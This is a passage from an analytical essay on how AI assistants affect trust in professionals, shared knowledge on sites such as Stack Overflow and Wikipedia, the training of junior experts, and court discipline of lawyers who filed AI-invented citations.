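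One of the 18 problems concerned a fence. A council had rejected a homeowner's planned metal fence and its color, and told the homeowner to put up a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer explained that the general rules limit a fence's height but not its color or material, unless the property is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park. That point might decide the dispute, but a reader who knows no planning law can't tell that it matters more than anything in ChatGPT's answer. The researchers didn't assess the accuracy of the advice, so the preference for ChatGPT doesn't prove that anyone's trust was misplaced.

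Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of AI medical advice in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in the journal *NEJM AI*. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, an early language model, also answer them. Four doctors judged 56 percent of GPT-3's answers accurate and the rest doubtful or wrong.

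About 100 people tried to guess whether answers came from a doctor or from AI, and they were right about half the time. They rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Another group of about 100 rated the answers without knowing their source.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
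| Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. They rated the accurate AI answers 0.2 points higher than the inaccurate ones, a difference too small to give them much protection against bad advice.

The participants weren't badly wrong to rate the AI's answers about equal to the doctors'. The doctors had typed brief replies on a website, some of them garbled, and couldn't ask the patient anything. Another group of doctors, who judged the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. The participants' mistake was to trust the bad AI answers nearly as much as the good ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but those that remain may be harder for a layperson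 to notice.

People can also like a chatbot's advice without choosing it as their adviser. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes a study that used 50 personal dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, more empathetic and better overall than the columnists', but preferred to take their own problems to a human.

In all these experiments the researchers hid the source at some point, whereas a person who opens ChatGPT knows what they are using. Failing to recognize AI writing matters more when it isn't labeled, for example in a forum reply. Chatbot users need to be able to tell good answers from bad ones, and many people now believe they can. In an earlier poll, KFF found that 56 percent of adults, and half of those who used AI, were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them. By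 June 2026, KFF found that most people using AI or social media were confident that they could. The two polls covered different groups, so they don't measure a trend precisely. But if confidence has grown, the experiment with HealthTap questions gives little reason to think that skill has too.

KFF also found that people who use AI or social media at least weekly for health information are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. This correlation doesn't show that chatbots cause those beliefs, because the finding combines AI with social media, and people who already doubt vaccines may look for sources other than their doctor. The beliefs were also more common among people without a trusted health care provider.

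Of the three ways trust could erode, this one has the strongest experimental support. It would also be the hardest to notice in an opinion poll, since people who can't tell good advice from bad may still report great respect for doctors.

### Who gets the blame

The evidence on blame is indirect. In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that the answers they were about to read came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The labels made little difference to most ratings. But people trusted the same accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them than when they believed a doctor had used AI, so the mention of AI somewhat reduced trust in the doctor.

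Schneiders and colleagues cite a study which found that people consider medical advice less reliable and less empathetic when AI is involved, even if a doctor supervises it. In another study they cite, 1,183 participants preferred a doctor working alone to a doctor with AI, and liked AI alone least. No mistake had come to light in either case, so participants were reacting to the use of AI rather than to an error. This reaction gives professionals a reason not to disclose that they use AI, which could make patients angrier if they find out after something has gone wrong.

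A study of office workers comes closer to showing that people blame others for bad AI output. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) cites its findings on "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half of the recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less capable, and 42 percent saw them as less trustworthy. This blame seems fair, because the colleague chose to pass the material on. It would seem unfair if patients who had followed a chatbot's bad advice at home came to think less of doctors they had never consulted, but none of these studies shows that happening.

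Bertina and Shakeri worry that nobody will take the blame for bad advice from chatbots. People consult chatbots as they would a counselor because they are cheap, always available and don't seem to judge. A fluent, responsive conversation also makes people feel that someone has understood them. But the model predicts the next word from patterns in text, and by itself it keeps no memory between conversations. So nobody has understood the question or vouches for the answer, and responsibility is spread among designers, companies, regulators and the user. Bertina and Shakeri call this "advisory intimacy without a subject". They add that users judge the advice by its polish and confident tone.

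The claim that the model cannot be responsible gives weak support to the claim that no one clearly is. Patients can sue a hospital, though it has no mind either. Bertina and Shakeri acknowledge that the finished product often remembers its users, and that a history of design decisions and safety training shapes its behavior. A company made those decisions and could be held responsible for them.

Part of the argument still holds despite this reply. A company that answers for a product used by millions is not accountable in the same way as a doctor who answers for one piece of advice to one patient. The doctor knows whose problem it is and could lose their career by handling it carelessly. Patients who trust a doctor partly for that reason have no equivalent reason to trust a chatbot, however good its answers are.

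### The decline that came before chatbots

A poll finding that Americans trust their doctors less than they did in 2020 wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because trust was already falling. In the Jotwell review of Hartzog and Silbey's article, the law professor Paul Horwitz writes that confidence in public and private institutions has dropped in the polls year after year. He argues that the loss of respect for rank and roles also began before AI, which would make AI at most an "accelerant". He gives the example of *New York Times* reporters who revolted against the paper's opinion editor in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

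Medicine shows signs of the same trend. Shekar and colleagues mention research in which patients increasingly trusted friends and family over physicians on health. In KFF's earlier poll, only 17 percent of adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

In the YouGov survey, 32 percent of baby boomers and older people go to a professional first with a health question, compared with 11 percent of Generation Z. Only 8 percent of Generation Z go to AI first, compared with 5 percent of the older group. Even if all the extra AI users would otherwise have started with a doctor, AI would account for only about 3 points of the 21-point gap. The rest must have other causes, which may include younger people being healthier and having less reason to know a doctor.

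Better evidence would come from following the same people over time to see whether trust falls faster among those who start using chatbots than among similar people who don't.

### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make the strongest claim that AI itself does the damage. They call current AI systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions, by which they mean the shared norms and rules of a field such as law or medicine, not organizations such as courts and hospitals. They assume that institutions survive only while people inside and outside them believe in their purpose and competence. That belief depends on expertise, on decisions that someone is accountable for, and on everyday dealings between people. They argue that AI undermines all three.

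Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise because it looks accurate enough for people to hand over their work, and they then lose the skill to do it. If the AI is right, the staff become less skilled and less valued, and if it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the errors, so the institution loses either way. But this reasoning would condemn almost any useful tool. A searchable database, for example, also deprives lawyers of practice in a law library. To show an overall loss, Hartzog and Silbey would need evidence that the lost skills matter more than the accuracy or time gained. They describe the research they cite on this as being at an early stage, and it includes a survey in which workers reported on their own mental effort. They also claim that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas. Their argument doesn't need that claim, which is risky to rely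 on while the models keep improving.

Hartzog and Silbey's premise about decisions is harder to answer. When an institution automates a choice, the people it affects may never learn the reasons. If a filter decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, patients find out that their care costs more but not whether there was a good reason. Hartzog and Silbey ask the reader to imagine a $100,000 tax bill from a system that nobody at the tax agency can explain. The person who gets the bill can't argue with it or tell whether others in the same position got one, and has no reason to regard it as legitimate. A more accurate system wouldn't solve this problem unless people could also learn the reasons for its decisions. But the premise concerns institutions that use AI to make decisions about people, and someone who asks an assistant about a rash hasn't given it any power over them.

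The last premise is that AI isolates people because it replaces conversations, such as those with a local pharmacist, and tends to flatter its users, who then lose practice in dealing with disagreement. Survey evidence doesn't yet show this happening on a large scale, at least in medicine. In the West Health survey, more than half of recent users consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor, and most still preferred a provider for sensitive conversations.

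Hartzog and Silbey conclude from these premises that institutions using AI will grow rigid, lose legitimacy and eventually fail, even if the technology companies intend no harm. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, thinks they are implicitly comparing AI with institutions as they ought to function, rather than as they do. A person who can't afford a lawyer, for instance, is choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but maintain that AI will make them worse.

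Horwitz finds Perlman's objection somewhat beside the point and suggests that the two sides disagree about how to treat risk. Perlman wants to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution because the collapse of an institution would be catastrophic and permanent. Precaution makes sense if lost trust can't be rebuilt, but Hartzog and Silbey mostly assert that it can't rather than show it.

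The AI researcher Gary Marcus praised the article, but in *How Generative AI is destroying society* he wished its title had referred to "generative" AI, since the critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible one. That change would fit the passages on chatbots better than those on sentencing and bail, where the software mostly makes predictions.

Hartzog and Silbey describe plausible ways for institutions to decay, and their point about unexplained decisions is convincing. Their "death sentence" claim goes much further, because it is true only if AI does more harm than good even where people use it carefully.

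### Whether AI helps people question professionals

The opposite hypothesis is that assistants make people better clients and patients. A person with a confusing letter from an insurer can ask an assistant what it means and how to reply, which is a small remedy for the unexplained decisions that worry Hartzog and Silbey.

The Gallup data provide some support for this. Of people who used AI for health information, 59 percent did so to research a question before seeing a doctor. According to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, 46 percent said it made them more confident when talking to a professional, and 22 percent believed it had helped them identify a concern sooner. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told PBS that patients who have used AI arrive with "more evolved questions". He welcomed this but insisted that AI is "an assistant but not an expert".

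These reports describe how people felt, not whether the answers were right. A wrong idea does less harm when the patient brings it to an appointment, where the doctor can correct it, than when the patient skips the visit. Another 19 percent in the Gallup survey felt able to skip a medical test after consulting AI, which could mean they avoided a pointless test or missed a necessary one.

If patients become better at questioning doctors, measured trust might fall because patients are judging more accurately when to trust them, as when someone catches a prescribing error with a chatbot's help. Trust might also fall because a chatbot misled the patient. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to collect cases in which a patient using AI disagreed with a doctor, and find out who was right.

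## Stack Overflow and the upkeep of shared knowledge

The commons of expertise consists of knowledge as well as trust, and people have to maintain that knowledge. The best record of how AI assistants affect this work comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers post questions, other programmers answer them for free, and readers vote on the posts. Programmers don't need a license, but the site's users do in public what members of a profession do for each other, correcting mistakes and leaving answers where others can find them. They have written about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which AI companies have used to train their models.

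New questions have almost stopped. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions, compared with 1,442 in July 2026. The counts leave out deleted questions, so they shrink a little over time. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, while PPC Land's later count is 3,314. Older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the true fall is probably slightly steeper than the table shows. The counts don't measure how many people still read the old answers.

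### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had already been falling for years. To separate ChatGPT's effect from this earlier decline, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with four others where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a similar Chinese site, where ChatGPT should have had less effect because OpenAI doesn't offer it in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, included because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

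The study's difference-in-differences method subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, so anything that affects all the sites equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. The method assumes that the sites would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT, and their trends were similar before its release.

Between ChatGPT's release and May 2023, weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow were on average 15 percent lower than predicted from the comparison sites. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25 percent after six months. The average gap for questions alone was 10 percent, though this estimate is less certain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25 percent as a lower bound, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, as did some mathematicians. They ended the analysis in May 2023 because later models were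 good at mathematics and easier to get in Russia and China, which left no unaffected sites to compare. The study therefore doesn't measure how much of the much larger fall since 2023 is due to AI.

The main rival explanation is that Stack Overflow drove people away. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and many users blamed strict moderators. PPC Land mentions research in which 49 percent of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) says AI sped up the decline but wasn't its only cause. Part of its evidence is that the company laid off 28 percent of its staff in October 2023, but that was almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Yahoo Answers, which closed in 2021, is a better example of a decline that AI didn't start.

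Moderation alone doesn't easily explain the timing. The number of questions asked each year fell by 39 percent in the six years to 2022 and by 92 percent in the three years after that. I suspect the two causes worked together, with people who disliked the site putting up with it until they had somewhere better to ask, then leaving quickly.

### Which questions disappeared

The loss would matter less if AI had taken over only the easy and repetitive questions, but early evidence suggested it hadn't. In the first six months, readers' votes on new posts barely changed, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that users with 1 to 10 earlier posts and users with 11 to 100 both cut back by roughly 21 percent. Posts from complete newcomers fell least, although they cite other research in which newcomers' posts fell sharply.

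Later data show a clearer change. According to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before generative AI to 6.7 percent three years later. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because votes measure how useful readers found a question, not how hard it was. Original questions even increased at first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that Neha Sharma and a coauthor, Li, found 3.9 percent more questions combining technical topics in new ways after ChatGPT's debut, or about 1,672 extra a month.

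But their data stop in 2023. In July 2026 Stack Overflow received fewer questions in total than that monthly increase, so programmers now rarely ask their hard and original questions there.

### What a private answer leaves behind

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer gains mainly from getting their own system working again. A clear public explanation would help many later programmers but benefit its writer very little. Stack Overflow got around this problem because people who were stuck had to ask in public, and the answers stayed there for everyone. With an AI assistant, the engineer gets the fix privately and leaves nothing for the next person with the same bug.

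The conversation may still be useful for training, but only to the company that owns the assistant. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expect this to give leading AI companies an advantage over competitors who relied on public data. They also worry that models trained on other models' output will get worse, like a photocopy of a photocopy. Sharma similarly describes AI systems as "thinning the source that created them".

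So far this has not stopped models from getting better at programming. One likely reason is that a computer can run a program and check the result, so companies can train on AI-written code that works. Acemoglu and colleagues make this exception for games, mathematical proofs and other fields where results can be checked mechanically. The exception applies much less to a legal opinion or a treatment plan, where it may take years to find out that the advice was bad.

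The loss also extends beyond one website. *Coding Alone?* followed individual programmers on GitHub, where people share code and comment on each other's work. It found that the link between programmers' output and their participation in public discussion had weakened. AI is a plausible reason, but the study didn't measure whether people were handing their thinking over to it.

Maintaining shared knowledge also means keeping bad material out. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the chatbot's release. Its moderators said the answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Court records need the same protection, as lawyers have filed documents citing cases that AI invented.

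Liu (2026) searched 3.8 million answers on 170 related sites for traces of AI, using 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure" (*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*). By 2023 these words appeared about 14 percent more often than the earlier trend predicted. They rose about 29 percent relative to similar ordinary words on the third of sites where people had edited answers least before ChatGPT, but didn't rise on the most edited third.

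The pattern follows how often authors revised their own answers, while editing by other people made little difference. It also appears among answers that nobody edited, which suggests that careful editing isn't what kept AI text out. People who care enough to revise their work may be less inclined to paste in a chatbot's answer, but Liu couldn't observe who used AI.

### Wikipedia's slower decline

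Wikipedia has declined much less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it, reported that page views by humans had fallen about 8 percent from the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. Marshall Miller of the foundation attributed the drop to generative AI and social media, and said that search engines answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's content (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). He also said that younger people look for information on video platforms instead. Google disputes that its AI summaries reduce traffic, according to BestMediaInfo's *Wikipedia traffic drops 8%*.

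Some of the 8 percent decline may come from how the foundation counts visitors. It found the decline only after suspicious traffic from Brazil led it to improve its bot detection. Until then, human visits had seemed to be holding up, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The foundation's chart shows revised counts only from April 2025. If similar bots were counted as people in 2024, the true decline is smaller than 8 percent.

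The comparison with Stack Overflow is also uneven, because page views measure reading and new questions measure writing. A Wikipedia article remains available when fewer people read it, and its contributors usually aren't writing because they need an answer. Every Stack Overflow page began with someone who needed an answer, which people can now get from AI. Wikipedia faces a slower danger, since the Wikimedia Foundation warns that fewer visitors may mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Acemoglu and colleagues cite early evidence of this from a study that found less reading and less writing on Wikipedia topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

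### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how far such a decline could go. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as one's symptoms. Each generation makes its decisions and passes its general knowledge to the next. The model has five main variables:

- *X* is the shared stock of general knowledge, measured by its precision (one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate).
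- *e* is the effort each person puts into learning.
- *A* is the accuracy of the AI's advice about a person's own situation, also measured as a precision.
- *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn.
- *d* is the rate at which general knowledge goes out of date.

If we leave out some scaling constants, a person understands their own situation with precision 1 + *e* + *A*. The 1 is what they already know, and learning and AI add the rest. Everyone's effort also adds *Ne* to the shared stock, which then loses some value as the world changes:

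1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *Ne*) + *d*

An estimate with precision *p* is close enough to be right with probability *G*(*p*) = 2Φ(√*p*) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds with probability *G*(*X*) × *G*(1 + *e* + *A*), and each person chooses the effort that maximizes this probability minus the burden of the effort.

When *A* rises, a person's own effort adds less to what the AI has already told them, so they put in less. This is sensible for each person, because their contribution to *X* was always too small to affect their own decision. But everybody cuts back, so *Ne* falls while knowledge goes out of date as fast as before, and *X* shrinks. People then have less general knowledge to apply to their own situations, so understanding those situations is worth less and effort falls further.

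The table gives the long-run result when *N* = 10, *d* = 0.1 and effort costs *e*²/2. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| AI accuracy (*A*) | Effort (*e*) | General knowledge right | Own situation right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 75% | 96% | 72% |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 37% | over 99% | 37% |

A moderately accurate AI improves decisions here, even though people know less in general, but a very accurate one makes decisions much worse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, people's welfare eventually falls as the AI's accuracy rises.

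Shared knowledge collapses completely only if a 1 percent drop in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4 percent, that is, if the elasticity of effort is above 4. When the stock of knowledge *X* is small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to *X*², while people choose effort proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than the effort needed for upkeep as *X* falls, and a small stock eventually disappears. A large stock also disappears once the AI is accurate enough.

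The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate this elasticity for any real profession. It suggests that effort is less elastic where rules set a minimum, such as the years of training that medicine requires. If that is right, licensing requirements protect the shared stock of knowledge as well as individual patients.

The result depends on the assumption that general knowledge comes only from people working on their own problems. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge itself, the stock of knowledge no longer falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it. If AI also gets good enough at pooling what people learn, the stock need not shrink at all. So the danger depends heavily on whether AI can discover things in addition to giving advice. That looks more likely in mathematics than in fields where nobody can check a result quickly.

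The collapse in welfare depends on a second assumption, that knowing one's own situation is useless without general knowledge. This assumption fits a doctor, who can't use a test result without understanding the disease. It fits a patient less well, since correct advice works whether or not the patient understands why, though a person or an AI system must still have worked out the treatment.

One remedy that follows from the model is to make AI less accurate on purpose. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the policy would temporarily halt AI that gives personal advice until the stock of shared knowledge recovers, then permanently cap its accuracy. I find this hard to accept for medicine. The calculation covers only the long-run average, so it leaves out patients who would go without good advice during the halt.

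The model also supports the gentler remedy of pooling human knowledge better, which always raises welfare in the model. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, prefers this remedy and stresses that the model doesn't show that catastrophe is certain.

### Whether professions can still train experts

Generations never overlap in the model, so the old cannot teach the young in person. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that adding overlap would change the paper's conclusions about stability. Professions rely heavily on overlap between generations to pass on tacit knowledge.

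In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) argues that AI could weaken this route too. Employers hired juniors to do junior work, and the profession got its next generation of experts as a by-product. If AI does the work, each employer saves a salary, while the harm from having fewer experts is spread across the whole profession. Ganuthula and Balaraman made a similar argument about firms that hire seniors whom others trained.

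Lovett adds that the shortage would appear late. If employers cut junior jobs in 2023, experienced people would still seem plentiful until about 2030, because other employers had trained them years before. By then, professions might lack people who can spot an AI's less obvious mistakes. Lovett presents this as a prediction and says most professions show no sign of it yet.

The evidence on junior jobs is mixed. Lovett cites American payroll data showing that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent, relative to other workers, between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8 percent. This fits Lovett's argument, but the figures aren't broken out for law or medicine, and they don't show that anyone has become less skilled. Lovett also cites a Danish study that found no effect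 on workers' earnings or hours in the first two years of generative AI.

The most direct evidence of lost skill in medicine concerns endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. In a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had worked with AI detection did worse without it than they had before it was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same period. These were also experienced doctors getting out of practice, which is a different problem from juniors never learning, and probably easier to fix.

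In law, the evidence is mostly argument, with little measurement. In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline describes what junior lawyers may miss. Drafting forty motions to dismiss a case teaches things that reading forty good ones wouldn't. Searching through cases by hand shows how they relate to each other, and losing a motion they expected to win teaches lawyers how far to trust their own judgment. An AI that supplies a finished draft or a confident summary takes away some of this practice. Cline even says that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft.

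The best experiment Cline cites measured what law students produced with AI, not what they could do afterward without it, so it doesn't test that claim. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly gave some of the students access to GPT-4. Those students worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently, and the weakest students gained most. Cline worries that such gains will hide how little a weak junior has learned, and that could well happen.

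Lovett cites another experiment, by Wiles and colleagues, that did test people afterward. Participants performed better while they had AI but had no advantage once they lost it. This shows that good work with AI is poor evidence of skill, but not that the AI users learned less than everyone else.

Lovett expects regulated professions to lose expertise more slowly, but puts legal research among the more vulnerable kinds of work and medicine among the less vulnerable. Licensing rules may help explain the difference. Doctors need a residency, so there can be no new doctors unless hospitals keep training posts open. Most American states will license a lawyer who has never worked under supervision, so practical training depends on firms choosing to hire juniors. Cline points out that the conduct rules for lawyers require competence and supervision but are written on the assumption that the profession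 will keep producing competent people. Even in medicine, the rules protect the training post but not the practice a resident gets in it, so a resident could spend the year approving an AI's suggestions.

A good counterargument is that AI can also teach. A junior lawyer could ask it to criticize a draft at any hour, or practice on invented clients without harming a real one. Lovett accepts that the effect depends on how people use AI. In one experiment Lovett describes, people were better at judging arguments when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated it. In a trial with doctors, a process that made them engage with the AI's reasoning improved their diagnoses. Both results support AI that makes people think, but neither shows that people kept the skill without the AI.

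Employers can also redesign entry-level roles around learning judgment, a proposal reported in *The professional judgment gap* (Runyon, 2026). But a firm that pays for this may lose the person it trained to a firm that didn't, which is the problem Lovett started with. A rule that applied to every firm would remove that disadvantage.

The harm from a shortage of experts in the 2030s would depend on how much checking AI still needs by then. Lovett assumes AI will need human oversight wherever mistakes are serious, and concedes that the argument changes if it doesn't. Professions can't know in advance whether it will, and they can't replace lost experts quickly, so there is a case for keeping some expert capacity as insurance.

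American aviation regulators already advise airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, because pilots who rely on automation get worse at it. Lovett suggests that continuing education could include regular tests without AI, which medical boards could add to their existing rules for renewing a license.

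## Lawyers who filed invented cases: how discipline works

Courts already enforce Haupt's position that professional duties bind the person who uses the software, so a lawyer who files something false that an AI assistant wrote is responsible for it. In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 for a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Such inventions, which lawyers call hallucinations, matter because American and English lawyers argue from earlier decisions, and a court that relies on an invented case is applying law that does not exist.

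### A prosecutor's brief in Georgia

A Georgia court sentenced Hannah Payne to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. She asked the trial court for a new trial. Assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie used AI software to draft the state's briefs opposing her and didn't check the cases it supplied, according to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion by Justice Land in *Payne v. State* (2026).

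Leslie also drafted the judge's decision. American trial judges often let one side prepare a proposed order, which they can edit before signing. The judge adopted much of Leslie's draft, as Scarcella reported, and denied Payne a new trial on September 12, 2025. The signed order contained nine citations to cases that either didn't exist or didn't support the points they were cited for.

Payne appealed. At the hearing on March 18, 2026, the justices asked Leslie whether those citations had been in the draft she gave the judge. She said she didn't believe so, and that someone had revised the order. The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her own briefs. Two days later they ordered the state to explain in writing how the citations had got there.

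Leslie replied with a brief and a sworn statement. She admitted using AI for the briefs and the proposed order, listed twelve more unsupported cases, and withdrew nine authorities from the brief she had filed in the appeal. Her employer, District Attorney Tasha Mosley, apologized to the court and reported that Leslie's discipline included a suspension from her job and a grievance with the State Bar, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026).

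On May 5 the court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months because she had filed citations that nobody had checked. To return, she must complete 12 extra hours of training in ethics, brief writing and the use of AI, and then petition for reinstatement. The court also admonished the district attorney's office, over the objection of two justices who thought Mosley had done enough by disciplining Leslie and promising new policies. The justices noted that Georgia's high court has no rule against using AI responsibly.

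The suspension applies to one court. Leslie's license to practice in the rest of Georgia depends on the grievance, and the justices wrote that their ruling had no bearing on what the State Bar might do.

Leslie's client, the state, now has to defend the conviction against the same motion again. Payne had done nothing wrong in the appeal, but she also has to wait, because the justices never ruled on her arguments. They vacated the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side had drafted. In October the superior court in Cherokee County, also near Atlanta, began requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

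### From a fine to the license

Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, was suspended for citing fake AI-generated cases and for other ethics violations, Court News Ohio reported in *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). In 2025 she represented a security company that had sued the city, and the city told the federal court that four cases in her brief didn't exist. The judge gave her until September to produce them. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include the four. At a hearing she offered three different cases, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The court fined her $7,500 and ordered her to send its ruling to her client and the local bar association. It declined to punish the client.

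In Ohio, a bar association can bring a complaint to a state board, which holds a hearing and recommends a penalty to the state supreme court. The Cleveland association's complaint against Wilson covered five client matters, and the court suspended her indefinitely on November 24, 2026. The invented cases were only part of the reason; in one of the other matters, a couple with a roofing dispute won $625,000 from her for malpractice. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how severely lawyers are punished for fake citations alone. The fine is a better guide. Wilson had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

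Suspension by one court can also lead to suspension elsewhere. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyer Mike Singh Sethi for six months over a brief with AI hallucinations and false statements about how he had used AI. Federal regulations then required the Board of Immigration Appeals to suspend him as well. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Judge Mullane (2026) rejected as speculative his argument that this would harm his clients, and barred him from the immigration courts for the same six months.

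The Ninth Circuit said that lighter penalties might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologized when they first corrected the brief. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found similar reasoning in several of the best-known orders. For example, a Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. Leniency for candor makes sense because a court needs to learn that a citation is false before it relies on it in a decision.

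Some lawyers try to repair the document instead. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a coverup, and the penalties and fees came to $110,204. In Vaquill's count, that is the largest total in an American case involving a lawyer. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a Delaware lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

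Judges also differ in how severe they are. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those in other recent cases.

### The duty to check

The American Bar Association explained how existing conduct rules apply to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state's courts adopt and enforce their own rules, but most states base theirs on the association's model. Lawyers who use generative AI must understand its limits well enough to use it competently. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that might learn from it and reveal it to others. They must correct false statements they made to a court. If they bill by the hour, they may charge only for the time they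 actually spent.

Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill). That flexibility is reasonable for a summary that stays inside the office, but a court filing allows little of it, because the lawyer who signs is responsible for every citation. Hawkins, a speaker at the association's technology conference, advised lawyers who discover they have cited a hallucinated case to write to the court immediately (the ABA Journal reported the remark as "Falling on your sword is the best option").

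Lawyers who buy a specialist product still have a duty to check the cases it cites. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that leading AI tools for legal research hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. Lawyers can also rely on AI by accident. In November 2026 English judges criticized a senior prosecutor's explanation for citing an invented case. The *Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to an extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Requiring lawyers to read the cases they cite would prevent that kind of mistake, but making them disclose AI use would do little about it.

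Doctors have comparable guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which advised in April 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI remains responsible for the decision and accountable to the board for any harm. Doctors should be able to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's recommendation. Following one without any reason of their own may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The Federation also tells doctors to be open with patients about using AI. Its guidance doesn't bind the state boards, which decide for themselves what to punish.

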